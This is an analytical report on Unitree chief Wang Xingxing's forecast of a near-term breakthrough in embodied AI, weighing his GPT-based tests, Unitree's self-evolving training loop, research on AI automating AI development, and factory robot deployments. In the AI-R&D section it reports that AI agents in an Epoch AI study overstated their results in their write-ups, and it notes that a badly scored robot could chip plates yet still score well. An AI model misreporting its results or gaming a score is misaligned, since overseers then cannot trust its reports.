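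Wang's published descriptions also leave out which tasks count, how long the robot may take, and whether it fails if it breaks something. A company could choose easy tasks and announce that its robot had passed. Even an honest tester would get an imprecise result from a small sample. If a robot passed in 24 of 30 homes, the true share of homes in which it would pass could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%.

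### Tidying a stranger's home

Wang's hope for household robots is a separate, smaller forecast. He said in Hangzhou on 22 October that people might be able to take any Unitree robot into an unfamiliar home and have it tidy a room on a single spoken request. He said this could happen "next year" (2027) if things went fast, according to 极客公园. He gave CCTV the same example that day as something he looked forward to.

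Earlier, at Hongqiao in November 2025, he had also imagined a robot that, "by this time next year", could enter a place it had never seen and run errands with objects that were new to it. He didn't promise this, but the date has passed, and at the end of November 2026 he still said that robots need more training for each new setting.

Unitree has done part of the work. In August, it demonstrated a model in a meeting room that could switch among seven or eight tasks, but it had collected the training data and trained the model in the same kind of room.

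Unitree's American rival Figure reported in September 2026 that its robot had tidied the living room in 40% of its attempts in unfamiliar homes, according to the columnist 韩工观察 in *具身智能，卡在哪* (2026). Figure chose the tasks and recruited the homes itself. Even so, one Unitree robot tidying one unfamiliar room in 2027 looks like a fairly modest prediction, and a video of it would be little evidence of how well the robot would do at most tasks in most homes.

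### The GPT-7 condition

Wang's forecast of 12 October depended on GPT-7, a model that another company had yet to release, but reports differ on how strongly. In 科创板日报's Chinese version, the breakthrough could come quickly because GPT-7 is coming out next year. TechRadar, drawing on the South China Morning Post, quotes Wang as referring to "say, a GPT-7 model released next year", which sounds more like an example of what a stronger model might do. China Daily presents GPT-7's release next year as settled.

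OpenAI had apparently announced neither a GPT-7 nor a date for one by early December 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the company's next class of models to be the smartest thing humanity knows of and to help discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Such a model could still be bad at sensing by touch that a cup is slipping.

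OpenAI also has reasons to take its time. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company said in August it was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment (in the usual sense, not Wang's). In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman similarly argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. GPT-6 Astra came out two weeks after Harrison Dupré's article, so slowing down evidently didn't rule out major releases. It is quite possible that OpenAI will release GPT-7 in 2027, though Wang has no influence over that decision.

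If it came out late in the year, robot makers would have little time to test it before 2028. But his forecast doesn't depend on this one model. Unitree develops its own models and works with other AI companies in China and abroad, CCTV reports, so a strong enough model from any of them would do. Ten days after the fair, Wang cited GPT-6 as the reason physical AI showed signs of a breakthrough, according to 科创板日报.

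### From a breakthrough to mass sales

Even if a laboratory passes the 80% test in 2027, robots won't be common that year. Wang told CCTV that demand might be on the order of a million robots in the first year after a breakthrough. If the breakthrough came at the end of 2027, making a million humanoids in 2028 would require Chinese factories to more than triple this year's output of roughly 100,000 by 2027, then more than triple it again the next year.

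He was also talking about demand, which factories may be unable to meet. A laboratory's best robot may need expensive hands or constant attention from engineers, and a company would have to turn it into one it can build cheaply and repair. Wang predicts that China will make more robots than cars some time between 2031 and 2036, which would put the mass market well after the breakthrough.

### Criticism of "one or two years"

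The most detailed criticism came from 韩工观察, on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, two days before the Hangzhou speech. The main objection is that Wang named a model but promised what an agent would do. An agent here is the whole system that acts on the spot, including its cameras, force sensors and software for correcting mistakes. Asked for a glass of water, a model can find the glass and list the steps, but it lacks data on how heavy or slippery the glass is. If the table is five centimetres higher than expected, the agent has to adjust. On this view, GPT-7 would make the robot better at planning but no better at handling objects.

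The objection is good largely because Wang accepts most of its premise. If robots mainly fail on contact, as he says, they need other things more than a better planner. To "solve" embodied AI, GPT-7 would have to help in some other way, perhaps by responding to touch or by writing better control software, which is what Wang is betting on. The sharp distinction between model and agent is less convincing, since some models already turn camera images directly into movements.

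韩工观察 also objects to success rates that mix tasks where small errors are harmless with tasks where they aren't. A towel can be folded slightly crooked, but turning a screw slightly too far can strip its thread. The article cites an outside test in which GPT-6 Astra managed up to 95% of simple grasps but only 10% of insertions that had to be accurate to the millimetre. The 80% test has the same weakness, because a robot could pass it on towels and cups and still be useless on an assembly line.

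The argument about data is harder to judge. According to the article, the world has about 500,000 hours of good recordings of physical interaction, and robots need 10 million or more. Yao Maoqing of AgiBot thought they might need 100 million. This tenfold difference between the estimates is a reason to doubt any date, including a late one.

The article overreaches in places. It argues that robots can't, in principle, work out for themselves what counts as doing better, however much time passes, because people set the standards and answer for the consequences. That may matter in surgery, but it doesn't prevent a robot from passing the 80% test, because a family can tell the robot how they like their towels. The article also claims that Wang's timetable moves forward with each GPT version number. This fits October 2026, but in July his dates had moved the other way. The answer it criticises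 was also more careful than the headlines, since Wang gave his caveats about factories in the same answer.

Unitree has tested robots in car plants since 2024. The article's simplest criticism is that the company hasn't published which plants it used, how long the robots ran or how often they succeeded, all of which it could release at any time.

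## Why Wang expects the barriers to fall soon

Wang is optimistic mostly because of AI models that other companies build. He thinks these models have mastered much of the work people do on computers, and that once engineers connect one to a robot, it can plan a job and navigate without special training. He sees the remaining problem as an engineering gap between the model and the machine, and he expects better models and more data from real robots to close it.

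### From the screen to the robot

Wang spent much of his Hangzhou speech on what models can already do on a screen. He mentioned mathematics, software and AI-generated video, and said he finds the expressions and emotions of AI-generated characters much better than those of real actors, according to 极客公园. Ten days earlier he had said that major updates were arriving every month or two, 财联社 reports. A robot maker can therefore hope for several better models a year without training any itself.

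Wang also explained why most people have noticed so little change. 邱 reports that Wang thinks a technology usually takes five to ten years to spread after its breakthrough. Wang's example was the internet, which took about a decade to go from the bubble of 2000 to everyday online shopping.

For most of the history of robotics, engineers had to supply a robot's knowledge of the world as well as its body. A robot that cleared tables needed software to recognise plates, rules for leftovers, and more rules for a glass left on a chair, and nobody could finish the list. On this argument, a general model already has much of that knowledge, and if it is good enough, it largely solves the open-ended part of the problem. What remains is narrower and easier to measure, such as how far the hand is from its target and how quickly the robot corrects the error.

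Solving that narrower problem would also help with nearly every task. A robot that can feel a plug catching on the edge of a socket can probably learn to feel a lid that is on crooked. Wang told the Hangzhou audience that he expected the sensor and movement errors to be solved soon.

This is a better argument than simply saying that AI is improving quickly, because it explains why progress on screen-based tasks should help robots. But it works only if general models supply the understanding and the remaining gap is as narrow as Wang thinks.

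Wang also argues from his own past mistake. In Shanghai he called "not believing in AI enough" his biggest error, and in Hangzhou he said that even now he wasn't convinced or firm enough. 极客公园 adds that he has suggested people multiply by ten the faith they had in AI five or ten years ago. He had recommended some AI-related shares to colleagues four or five years earlier, and he told the audience that with more faith some of them might now be ten or more times richer.

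General AI models have repeatedly improved faster than Wang expected, so it is reasonable for him to expect further rapid progress. But he was too hopeful about robots, and the errand-running robot he hoped to see by November 2026 hasn't arrived. His current forecast depends on progress in both.

His company sounded more doubtful as recently as July, before it had tried GPT-6 Astra. Irving Chen, a Unitree director for the Asia-Pacific region, told a conference in Tokyo that large language models were powerful in the virtual world but had yet to show the same ability when controlling hardware, according to Nikkei Asia's *China’s Unitree says “GPT moment” for robots remains years away*.

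### The GPT-6 tests

In one test, Unitree's engineers connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot and prompted it to paint. 邱 reports that they had written no complex program. The robot painted, but it also changed colours and washed its brush, which the engineers hadn't expected. In *王兴兴：尽可能相信AI，我真的很害怕浪费每一天*, the technology column 节点AI (2026) quotes Wang as saying that the robot saw a tray for rinsing brushes beside it, went over to clean the brush, and carried on painting.

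Wang discussed the painting robot again in Shanghai on 5 November. He said it changed the water for its brush and mixed its own colours, and that getting a colour right takes fairly high precision, according to VnExpress' *CEO Unitree khoe robot hình người có thể vẽ tranh* (2026). In the other test, the robot recognised a Go board and placed stones on it accurately.

Wang stresses that both tests involved "zero training", meaning nobody trained the model for these tasks. But GPT-6 had presumably already learned from its training data that painters rinse their brushes, and where Go stones belong. Press reports don't describe the software that turned the model's decisions into joint movements. If the model only named a point and Unitree's own controller moved the hand there, the test was mainly one of planning. It would be more impressive if the model had worked out the movements itself. Wang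 says the model controlled the robot directly, which could mean either.

The brush-washing is the best evidence for his argument. With older methods, a programmer would have had to foresee that the brush would get dirty and spoil the next colour, and that the tray was there to prevent this. The robot apparently worked this out from a camera image and general knowledge. If robots can do this often, programmers won't need to write the long list of rules for clearing a table.

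Painting is a weaker test of whether a robot can be accurate to within a few millimetres. Bristles bend, so a hand that is 3 mm too low paints a thicker line and breaks nothing. The line also doesn't have to be exact unless someone asked for a particular picture. Mixing paint does require care, as Wang says, but the robot can see the result through its camera and correct the colour, whereas a slightly misaligned plug gives no such visible, harmless warning.

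Unitree hasn't said how many attempts either test took, how often the robot succeeded, how fast it worked or whether a person stepped in. China Daily quotes Wang as calling the results on various robots "actually very good", without figures. On 5 November he showed videos instead of a live demonstration. VnExpress, citing the South China Morning Post, says this may make the claim somewhat less convincing.

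The number of attempts matters because companies naturally show the good ones. Suppose a robot succeeds only one time in five. If its engineers film ten independent attempts, the chance that they get at least one good video is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. Even ten successes out of ten would leave a lot of doubt, since a robot with a true success rate of 74% would manage that about one time in twenty. Speed matters too. A pause of ten seconds between brushstrokes does a painting no harm, but it would make the same robot useless on most assembly lines.

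One genuine success is still enough to show that a robot can wash its own brush without instructions, which is a real advance. But Unitree needs a success rate to show that the robot could do a job.

### The self-evolution system

Wang also wants AI to do much of the work of developing robots. Engineers now spend a lot of time collecting data, training and tuning to teach a robot a new skill, 邱 reports, and a skill that works in the laboratory may need adjusting again elsewhere. Unitree is building a system it calls "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution V1" to automate this work.

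China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) describes the plan as Wang presented it in August. An AI model searches research papers, writes robot control code, tests it in simulation and then runs it on a real robot. AI systems and human engineers evaluate the results and feed them back, and the process repeats.

In an invented example, Unitree wants a robot to put plates in a dish rack. The AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps) finds papers on fitting objects into slots by touch. It writes a controller and a scoring rule that rewards upright plates and penalises hard knocks. Thousands of simulated robots practise with plates of different weights, and the agent loads the best controller onto a real robot. In 50 attempts, the robot gets 31 plates into the rack. Force readings show that in most of the failures, the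 plate hit a wire and the robot kept pushing. The agent rewrites that part of the code, and the simulated robots practise again.

Wang expects this loop to speed up by itself as the general models inside it improve. According to 财联社, he reasons that every monthly or yearly improvement in these models makes the whole system more capable. That is plausible for most of the steps. A better model should choose more relevant papers, write code with fewer mistakes, and more reliably diagnose from the force readings why a plate fell, which saves rounds of testing. Unitree would get these gains without changing its robots.

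He also expects the loop to improve as more robots are used, because they will produce more real-world data. In Shanghai, Wang said that data from real robots remained crucial for the last few centimetres and for raising success rates (胡, 2026, *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿*). Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robotics company Sharpa, said on the same panel that recordings of people at work give the robot a start, simulation lets it practise many variations, and data from real robots corrects the differences between simulation and reality.

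A calculation shows why numbers help. Suppose the current controller succeeds 90% of the time and engineers want to know whether a new version reaches 95%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size), the number of attempts they need with each version is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 430

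At one minute per attempt, comparing the two versions takes a single robot more than 14 hours. A hundred robots could do it in about nine minutes. Simulation can run thousands of attempts at once, so testing on real robots is likely to be the slowest step, and a company that makes robots cheaply has an advantage there.

The name "self-evolution" suggests more independence than the system has. 胡 reports that Wang said in Shanghai that the approach was still at a primitive stage in robotics and that human engineers still did the training and debugging. Wang thought AI could take over writing code, training and deployment while people judged and scored the results, and that people might do less as the models gained experience. In August he described engineers and AI systems sharing the evaluation, and by 22 October 邱 was describing an automatic evaluation system. These may be different stages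 of one plan, but it matters who does the scoring, because a robot scored on keeping plates upright can chip every plate and still score highly if the scorer does not penalise chips.

Unitree has published the design of this system but few results. 邱 notes that its training efficiency, its ability to transfer skills and its success rate in real settings remain unproven. Even one comparison between the time the loop took to teach a robot a new task and the time Unitree's engineers would have needed would help.

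The design is also weak at contact tasks, where Wang most needs it to work. Simulators handle contact less well than backflips, so an agent could spend a night perfecting a controller for a simulated plug that doesn't behave like a real one. Wang would presumably answer that tests on real robots expose the difference and better models help correct the simulator. Analysts at CITIC Securities, quoted by 财联社, see progress by GPT-6 and Gemini 4 in building simulations from real scenes. That would make the loop more useful for contact tasks, though it would still need many real attempts.

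Real data is also hard to get, because it depends on robots already doing useful work. Wang admits that Unitree's robots aren't yet efficient or versatile enough for large-scale deployment, and a robot that dances or guides museum visitors learns little about inserting plugs. Unitree can instead pay for robots to practise in its own factories and laboratories, but this is slower and more expensive than having customers' robots collect data as they work.

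Factories also have useful data, but they tend not to share it. At the Shanghai panel, Wang Jian, who directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab, asked manufacturers such as Haier and Schneider to share their industrial data with robot companies. He said that companies kept this data locked away, and that it would be hard to integrate AI with industry until they shared it.

### AI that improves AI

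Wang is encouraged by what he believes is happening inside the leading AI laboratories. If AI models can largely improve themselves, an AI that improves robots seems a natural next step. 胡 reports that he expected the top companies to have more or less reached self-evolution "this year or next", while 极客公园 quotes him as saying in a speech ten days later that they had already achieved it. In 节点AI's more cautious account of the same speech, models had begun to do this to some extent, writing programs and collecting data with people guiding them.

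The research group Epoch AI published evidence against the bolder version in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results.

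The test used a single human invention as its benchmark, so a different invention might have produced a different result. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still didn't fully solve the task. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It accepts that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but argues that in much of AI research success isn't easy to check.

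A month later, the evaluation group METR published evidence to the contrary. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI was making progress about two-thirds faster than it would otherwise have been.

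Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But METR saw the evidence itself, and its other work is consistent with its assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also found fast progress in public models, and found that progress increasingly hard to measure.

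The two sets of findings are compatible because Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with a new method on their own, while METR estimated how fast a laboratory of people and AI was moving. A laboratory can double its speed while people still supply many of the best ideas. Wang is therefore roughly right if he means that AI now does a large share of the work under human guidance, but too early if he means that the models improve themselves without that guidance.

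His robot system depends mostly on the weaker claim. Writing a controller, running it in simulation and raising a score are well-specified tasks, the kind on which METR found rapid progress. Epoch AI's result is more worrying if the last few millimetres require a new idea, such as a different way for models to learn from touch. The overstated write-ups also suggest that an agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether a robot has learned to stack plates.

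Faster coding also speeds up robot development less than software development. Suppose a new skill takes 20 days, with 12 for reading, coding and debugging, three for simulation and five for tests on real robots. If AI does the first 12 days' work in one day, the skill still takes nine days, and even instant coding would only reduce that to eight. Nine days would be a large improvement for Unitree, but going much faster would also require quicker simulation and more robots for testing.

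### Outside models and Unitree's interests

Wang acknowledged in Hangzhou how much Unitree depends on others. He said that it was still a new company and that it wasn't realistic for it to build the same models as the world's leading laboratories, 极客公园 reports. Unitree has about 30 researchers working on its own AI models that predict how objects behave, according to VnExpress. In August Wang admitted that Unitree was "lagging behind" in applying physical AI models to real settings, Calcalistech reports.

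The company is spending to catch up. Nikkei Asia reported in July that the company intended to put nearly half the proceeds of its share sale into research on embodied intelligence. The sale raised about 6 billion yuan before costs, so the research would get just under 3 billion. Competing for researchers is also expensive. VnExpress reports that UBTech, another Chinese humanoid maker, has advertised a chief scientist position with a package worth up to 124 million yuan, or about $18 million.

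Using an outside model affects how a robot works as well as who gets paid. Wang said on the Shanghai panel that AI for movement needs fairly little computing power and can run on the robot, but decision-making and large deployments still have to rely on the cloud. Xiang would rather have the computing close to the robot, which has to respond to its surroundings in real time, but he said onboard computers can't yet handle the load. A robot can paint or play Go while relying on answers from a distant data centre, but contact tasks need a fast onboard controller, which Unitree or another robotics company still has to build.

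This dependence explains why optimism about AI suits Unitree. Companies with both the best models and their own robots would probably win if good robot brains remained rare and difficult to build, but if anyone can rent one, the advantage returns to whoever builds bodies cheaply. 极客公园 concludes that Unitree's whole strategy rests on faith in AI, and that the faster AI improves, the sooner the company benefits from its manufacturing scale.

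Unitree's shares rose by 16% on 19 October and another 6% the next day, 节点AI reports, and the company then issued a notice reminding investors that humanoid robots were at an early commercial stage. Unitree warned that the technology and the demand were both uncertain, and that its valuation could fall if large-scale sales disappointed. The notice is worth reading alongside the speech, though notices to investors are naturally more cautious.

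Two other optimists add little independent support because they also run robot companies. Wang Qian, founder of the Chinese company X Square Robot, expects the breakthrough within about a year, according to VnExpress, and Wang He of Galbot expects it by 2028, according to Calcalistech. Wang Dong, a co-founder of the chip designer Moore Threads, was more cautious. He said physical AI had developed more slowly than expected because data was badly lacking and hardware cost too much, VnExpress reported. His doubts are somewhat more credible because a chip company would also profit from a robot boom.

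The missing success rates for the GPT-6 tests are a bigger problem than they would be if a university had run the tests, because Unitree sells robots and chooses which videos and numbers to publish.

Those interests don't show that Wang is wrong. Whether a better model can help a robot seat a plug depends on the model and the robot, and Wang would have the same interest in saying it can if that were true. He may also have built his company around cheap, capable hardware because he already expected the intelligence to come from elsewhere.

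His view doesn't entirely suit Unitree's interests either. In the personal computer business, Microsoft and Intel made most of the money while PC makers competed on thin margins. Robot makers could end up in the same position as those PC makers if a few AI companies control the models that run the robots. A Chinese company that relies on an American model also risks losing access to it.

Wang hasn't always said what would help the share price, either, since he gave his ten-year warning the day after Unitree's listing.

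## The view that robots will enter paid work one task at a time

Many companies that supply and run factories expect robots to spread through the market one workstation at a time, before any machine can do everything. A factory manager who is thinking of buying a robot needs to know whether it can load a particular tray quickly and reliably enough to pay for itself. The manager can judge that without knowing whether the ChatGPT moment will come in 2027 or 2036.

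Buyers at the Shanghai industry fair in October, where Wang made his GPT-7 remark, had the same priorities. *部署要几天？成功率几个9？* (虎嗅, 2026) reports that buyers who used to gather round backflipping robots now asked how many days deployment takes, how many nines the success rate has (99.9% has three), and how soon the robot pays for itself. In a 1,200-square-metre mock workshop at the fair, robots stacked boxes and plugged in optical modules.

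### ABB's speed test

Han Chen heads the Chinese business of ABB Robotics, an established maker of industrial robots. He told Yicai during the fair that a robot with embodied AI has no real production value if it works more slowly than a person. He said a factory might use such a robot to collect data or do research, but never for regular production.

This rule makes sense for an assembly line, where one slow station delays all the others, but it is too strict for some other jobs. In its coverage of a Shanghai AI fair in July, the Chinese technology outlet 光锥智能 described a Galbot robot that lifts boxes of up to 50 kilograms and moves 80 to 90 an hour. The outlet judged that robots like this still do less per hour than people. But few people can lift 50 kilograms all day without getting hurt, and Han himself wants robots to take over dangerous, unpleasant and monotonous jobs first.

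Han also warned that AI models change so quickly that a manufacturer that ties its production to one version may see it replaced before the robots have paid for themselves. He recommended building AI into established programming and simulation software that can accept new models, and starting with jobs that are easy to check, such as warehouse work and driving screws. The advice suits ABB, which sells this kind of software.

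An outdated robot can still load trays, but its supplier may stop supporting it, or a competitor may wait a year and buy a faster one for less. Wang's optimism makes this worry more serious, because if GPT-7 might solve embodied AI in 2027, a factory has a good reason not to buy robots in 2026 that need four years to pay for themselves.

### Tablets in Nanchang

The best-documented deployment is at a plant in Nanchang where Longcheer Technology, a contract manufacturer, makes tablets. AgiBot supplied its G2 robots, which have two arms and a torso on a wheeled base. The Robot Report, a trade publication, calls them "semi-humanoid". The robots take tablets off a conveyor, place them in test boxes with millimetre accuracy, and set the faulty ones aside.

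In April, four G2s worked an eight-hour shift on a live stream. Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026) reports that each operation took 18 to 20 seconds and that the robots handled 310 tablets an hour, almost as fast as people. They therefore narrowly failed Han's test. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that the robots completed 2,283 tasks without an error. That is a good result, but a robot that fails on average once in every 760 tasks would still complete that many without an error about one time in twenty.

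AgiBot followed this with a six-day live stream in June. AGIBOT (2026) reports more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99%. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) says the test used eight robots and ran around the clock, but six full days would be 144 hours, well above the figure AgiBot reports.

Longcheer, the customer, has confirmed part of this. Li Long, who runs its robotics division, said in AgiBot's April announcement that the robots had met all the key targets (AGIBOT, 2026). He also told reporters that Longcheer expected to have 100 of them by the third quarter. AgiBot reported the success rates itself, although the live stream would have made a large exaggeration risky.

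### What 99.99% means

The Nanchang line handles about 3,000 tablets a shift. If one tablet in 10,000 goes wrong, the expected number of failures per shift is

3,000 × 0.0001 = 0.3

or roughly one failure every three shifts. At 99.9% there would be three failures per shift, and at 98% there would be 60, which is why buyers count the nines.

However, AgiBot measured success per task. In June its robots performed 64,828 tasks while the line produced 17,625 tablets, or nearly four tasks per tablet. At a 99.99% success rate, that means six or seven failures in six days, or about one a day. This is still excellent if a worker only has to straighten a tablet and restart the robot.

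But the figure is no guide to how a G2 would do in an unfamiliar kitchen. Almost 65,000 attempts are enough to measure the failure rate well, but only for the job the robots were doing. The tablets are flat and rigid and arrive on the same conveyor. Our Today reports that the robots can adapt if a tablet is up to a centimetre out of place. In a kitchen, the robot would have to deal with wet glasses, sticking drawers and a pan left on top of the plates. Even a different tablet requires changing the line over and retraining the robots, which can take up to four hours.

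### Car parts and boxes

AgiBot's G2 also assembles parts at Joyson Electronics, a car-parts maker, using three locating pins. Yan Yixing, a vice president in AgiBot's embodied AI business, told Shanghai Securities News that its fastest cycle time there was 12.97 seconds and its success rate 99.9%. At that speed, the robot would complete about 2,200 cycles in eight hours and fail about twice. These figures come from AgiBot, and the average cycle is presumably slower than the fastest. If the figures are roughly right, robots can already do some precise contact tasks when engineers control the setting.

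A purchase is a different kind of evidence because the customer has risked its own money. In 2025 the car-parts supplier Fulin bought nearly 100 of AgiBot's wheeled A2-W robots for tens of millions of yuan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). That is several hundred thousand yuan each. The sale shows that Fulin expected the robots to be useful, but not that they have paid for themselves.

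The Kargo10, a wheeled humanoid from the Chinese robot maker JAKA, moves boxes in a car-headlamp factory. Staff at the company's stand told Shanghai Securities News that it started there in July and that its time per box had fallen from 105 seconds to 28. They also said that deployment in a new setting now took 57 days. They described the customer only as a world-famous parts company, which makes the figures hard to check, and did not say how long a person takes to move a box.

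Yicai visited Zhaofeng, a car-parts factory in Hangzhou, in October and saw 15 humanoids made by Leju loading parts at different stations. They seem to have legs, since Zhaofeng's chairman, Kong Aixiang, said that at first they couldn't stand and fell over. He had expected to unpack them, charge them and switch them on like a phone, but they needed about 15,000 practice attempts just to learn to grasp the parts.

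The robots now succeed 98% of the time and take just over 30 seconds per load. Kong hopes to cut the time to 15 seconds within a year, and estimates that the robots would then pay for themselves in three to four years. If the savings are proportional to output, they would take six to eight years at today's speed, long enough for Han's warning about outdated models to matter a great deal. Kong isn't neutral, because Zhaofeng and Leju have a joint venture.

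Actual output may also be lower than the cycle time would allow. The robots have worked for about 1,000 hours in total and helped to make just over 60,000 parts, or about one a minute. A robot that loads a part every 30 seconds should load two a minute. The robots may have been slower in the early months, or spent time waiting for parts.

Zhaofeng's engineers typically spend two to three hours of the working day adjusting machines when production switches to a different part. They have suggested that robots could do this outside working hours. The factory would then gain that time for production, and it would hardly matter if the robots were slow.

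Carmakers are also testing robots in their own plants. According to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), Xiaomi reports a 98% success rate at a station that fits self-tapping nuts, about one percentage point below human workers, and 90% at sorting console covers and folding bins. Xiaomi makes both the robots and the cars, so it can accept a success rate that an outside customer might refuse.

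### The ice-cream robot

Sharpa has tried the same approach in a shop. On 29 August its wheeled humanoid, North, began making ice cream at a Dairy Queen store in Shanghai. The job has 55 steps, from pulling a paper cup off the stack to turning the finished ice cream upside down to show that it doesn't fall out.

*机器人“手作”冰淇淋出品稳了！ROI转正还需时间* (胡, 2026) describes an hour spent watching the robot make ice cream. The results were consistently good, apart from a few fallen crumbs, and when the robot failed to pick up a spoon, it soon adjusted its movement and grip. But each portion took about six minutes, compared with two or three for a skilled employee. The robot could make only the Oreo flavour and served customers who had ordered in advance, while staff served everyone else.

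Sharpa and Dairy Queen say they did not modify the store's existing environment, according to KrASIA's *Sharpa raises over RMB 4.5 billion as it puts robots to work*. The robot does use the same machines and tools as people, but 胡 reports that the companies renovated the shopfront and set up a separate workroom for it.

TMTPost puts the success rate at 90%. With 55 steps, each step must succeed about 99.8% of the time, counting any retries. That is impressive for a robot handling soft cups and sticky ice cream, but a shop can't keep spoiling one order in ten.

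North fails Han's speed test, and its owners don't really dispute this. Sharpa's co-founder Li Yifan told TMTPost that the project loses money and that its main purpose is to improve the system and collect data, which Han would accept as a use for a slow robot. Xu Weilun, chief executive of the group that runs the store, said they hadn't judged the project purely by its return on investment. So a real customer is using the robot, but not for the reason the one-task view would predict.

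Sharpa nonetheless plans to put 30,000 robots into restaurants, shops and hotels, its co-founder Xiang Shaoqing said at the Shanghai fair, according to 胡. At the end of August, no other Dairy Queen store was using North yet. Feng Yuan, a robotics veteran, told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that the real test was whether the store kept using the robot once the novelty wore off. Feng hoped the store wouldn't turn out to be just a pop-up shop.

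Li says the project will make money if the robot works as fast as a person, lasts more than ten years and costs around 100,000 yuan instead of several hundred thousand. North takes at least twice as long as a person, and it is too new for anyone to know whether it will last that long.

### Unitree's partner programme

Unitree is also taking this route, despite Wang's hopes for GPT-7. It runs pilots in factories, and at the Shanghai fair it showed a flexible manufacturing system that uses collaborative robots, which can work safely beside people. Its partner programme, 宇创计划, is for companies that adapt robots to particular industries or supply parts, data and software.

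The programme offers investment, robots and introductions to customers. Reports differ on when it began, but the mid-September date in 千龙网 fits Wang's statement on 22 October that it had been running for a little over a month. He said it had attracted more than 200 projects and that Unitree planned to support over 200 companies.

The member company that compared its assigned tasks to exam questions also hopes for a discount if it later buys Unitree's robots. According to the article on 千龙网, another member sees robot companies building rival camps, much as internet companies once did. A partner might start by developing software for Unitree's robots and end up with Unitree as a shareholder.

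This arrangement is good for Unitree. Fitting a robot to a parcel depot takes weeks of work that has little to do with building robots, and a small company that knows the parcel business can probably do it better than Unitree can. Unitree also gets to try hundreds of uses without hiring a team for each. The partners take more risk. If a general model soon makes it easy to teach a robot to sort parcels, much of their custom work will lose its value. The 200 projects are only proposals, and many may never reach a paying customer.

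### New engineering at each site

Wang would probably reply that all these successes are narrow. A robot that loads tablets in Nanchang has learned that job in one factory, and somebody has to repeat much of the work for the next. The deployment times mostly support this argument.

| Deployment | Preparation |
|---|---|
| AgiBot at Longcheer | Four months for the project, up to four hours for a change of tablet |
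| JAKA's Kargo10 | 57 days for a new setting |
| Leju at Zhaofeng | About 15,000 practice grasps |
| Sharpa at Dairy Queen | Several months |

AgiBot's best-known figure, 36 hours, covers only the time needed to integrate the robots into the production line. The whole project took four months, according to Li Long. A second tablet factory would presumably take less time, because AgiBot has already solved many of the problems.

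Some of the work is hard to foresee. In Shanghai, Sharpa's team found that after an hour or two the machine's ice cream came out warmer, so it stirred and stuck differently. Li said they hadn't met this problem in simulation, so they had to collect data from the machine after different running times and train the model on it. Chang Li, a vice president at JAKA, said that customers' sites are far less tidy than an exhibition hall. But even at the July fair, 光锥智能 found that many teams had arrived early to collect data on site and adjust their models overnight.

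But months of engineering can be worthwhile if enough robots use the result. If every site needed 57 days, as JAKA's do, and took 15 robots, as Zhaofeng did, one team of engineers could equip about six sites a year with a total of 90 robots.

At the fair, Shanghai's government announced a target of 8,000 humanoids in the city's factories by 2028. On these assumptions, about 45 teams could install them in two years, so site engineering shouldn't keep the city from meeting the target. 虎嗅 thinks the target will bring orders to robot makers, which is likely, but it may also encourage some factories to buy robots that never pay for themselves.

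Wang's threshold for truly widespread robots, ten million a year, would require more than 110,000 such teams. Homes would require far more teams for the same number of robots, because each home usually needs only one. A team that spent 57 days on each home would equip six a year. The one-task approach can therefore put thousands of robots to work, and perhaps hundreds of thousands, but it can't produce the market Wang describes unless preparation becomes much faster.

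The approach also needs robots that can generalize to some extent if it is to make sense in factories. If a station will do the same thing for ten years, a simple purpose-built machine is usually faster and cheaper than a robot with two arms and a torso. AgiBot accepts this in its June announcement, which recommends traditional automation for fixed, high-speed work and its own robots for jobs that change more often. The more often a job changes, the more the buyer depends on quick retraining, so factory buyers want a modest version of the generalization Wang wants for homes.

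光锥智能 reports that many companies now reuse engineers' work by giving their robots a library of basic skills, such as gripping, inserting and folding, and letting an AI agent choose among them for each job. Adapting an existing skill takes much less time than retraining a whole model, which can take months in a new setting. The outlet doubts that this approach will ever lead to a fully general robot, and sees it as a way to cope with today's shortage of data.

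JAKA uses a similar system. According to 虎嗅, the company reports that roughly 200 training examples were enough for more than 85% success on a continuous assembly job lasting about two minutes. Few factories would accept one failure in seven, but 200 examples is a small starting set compared with Leju's 15,000 grasps.

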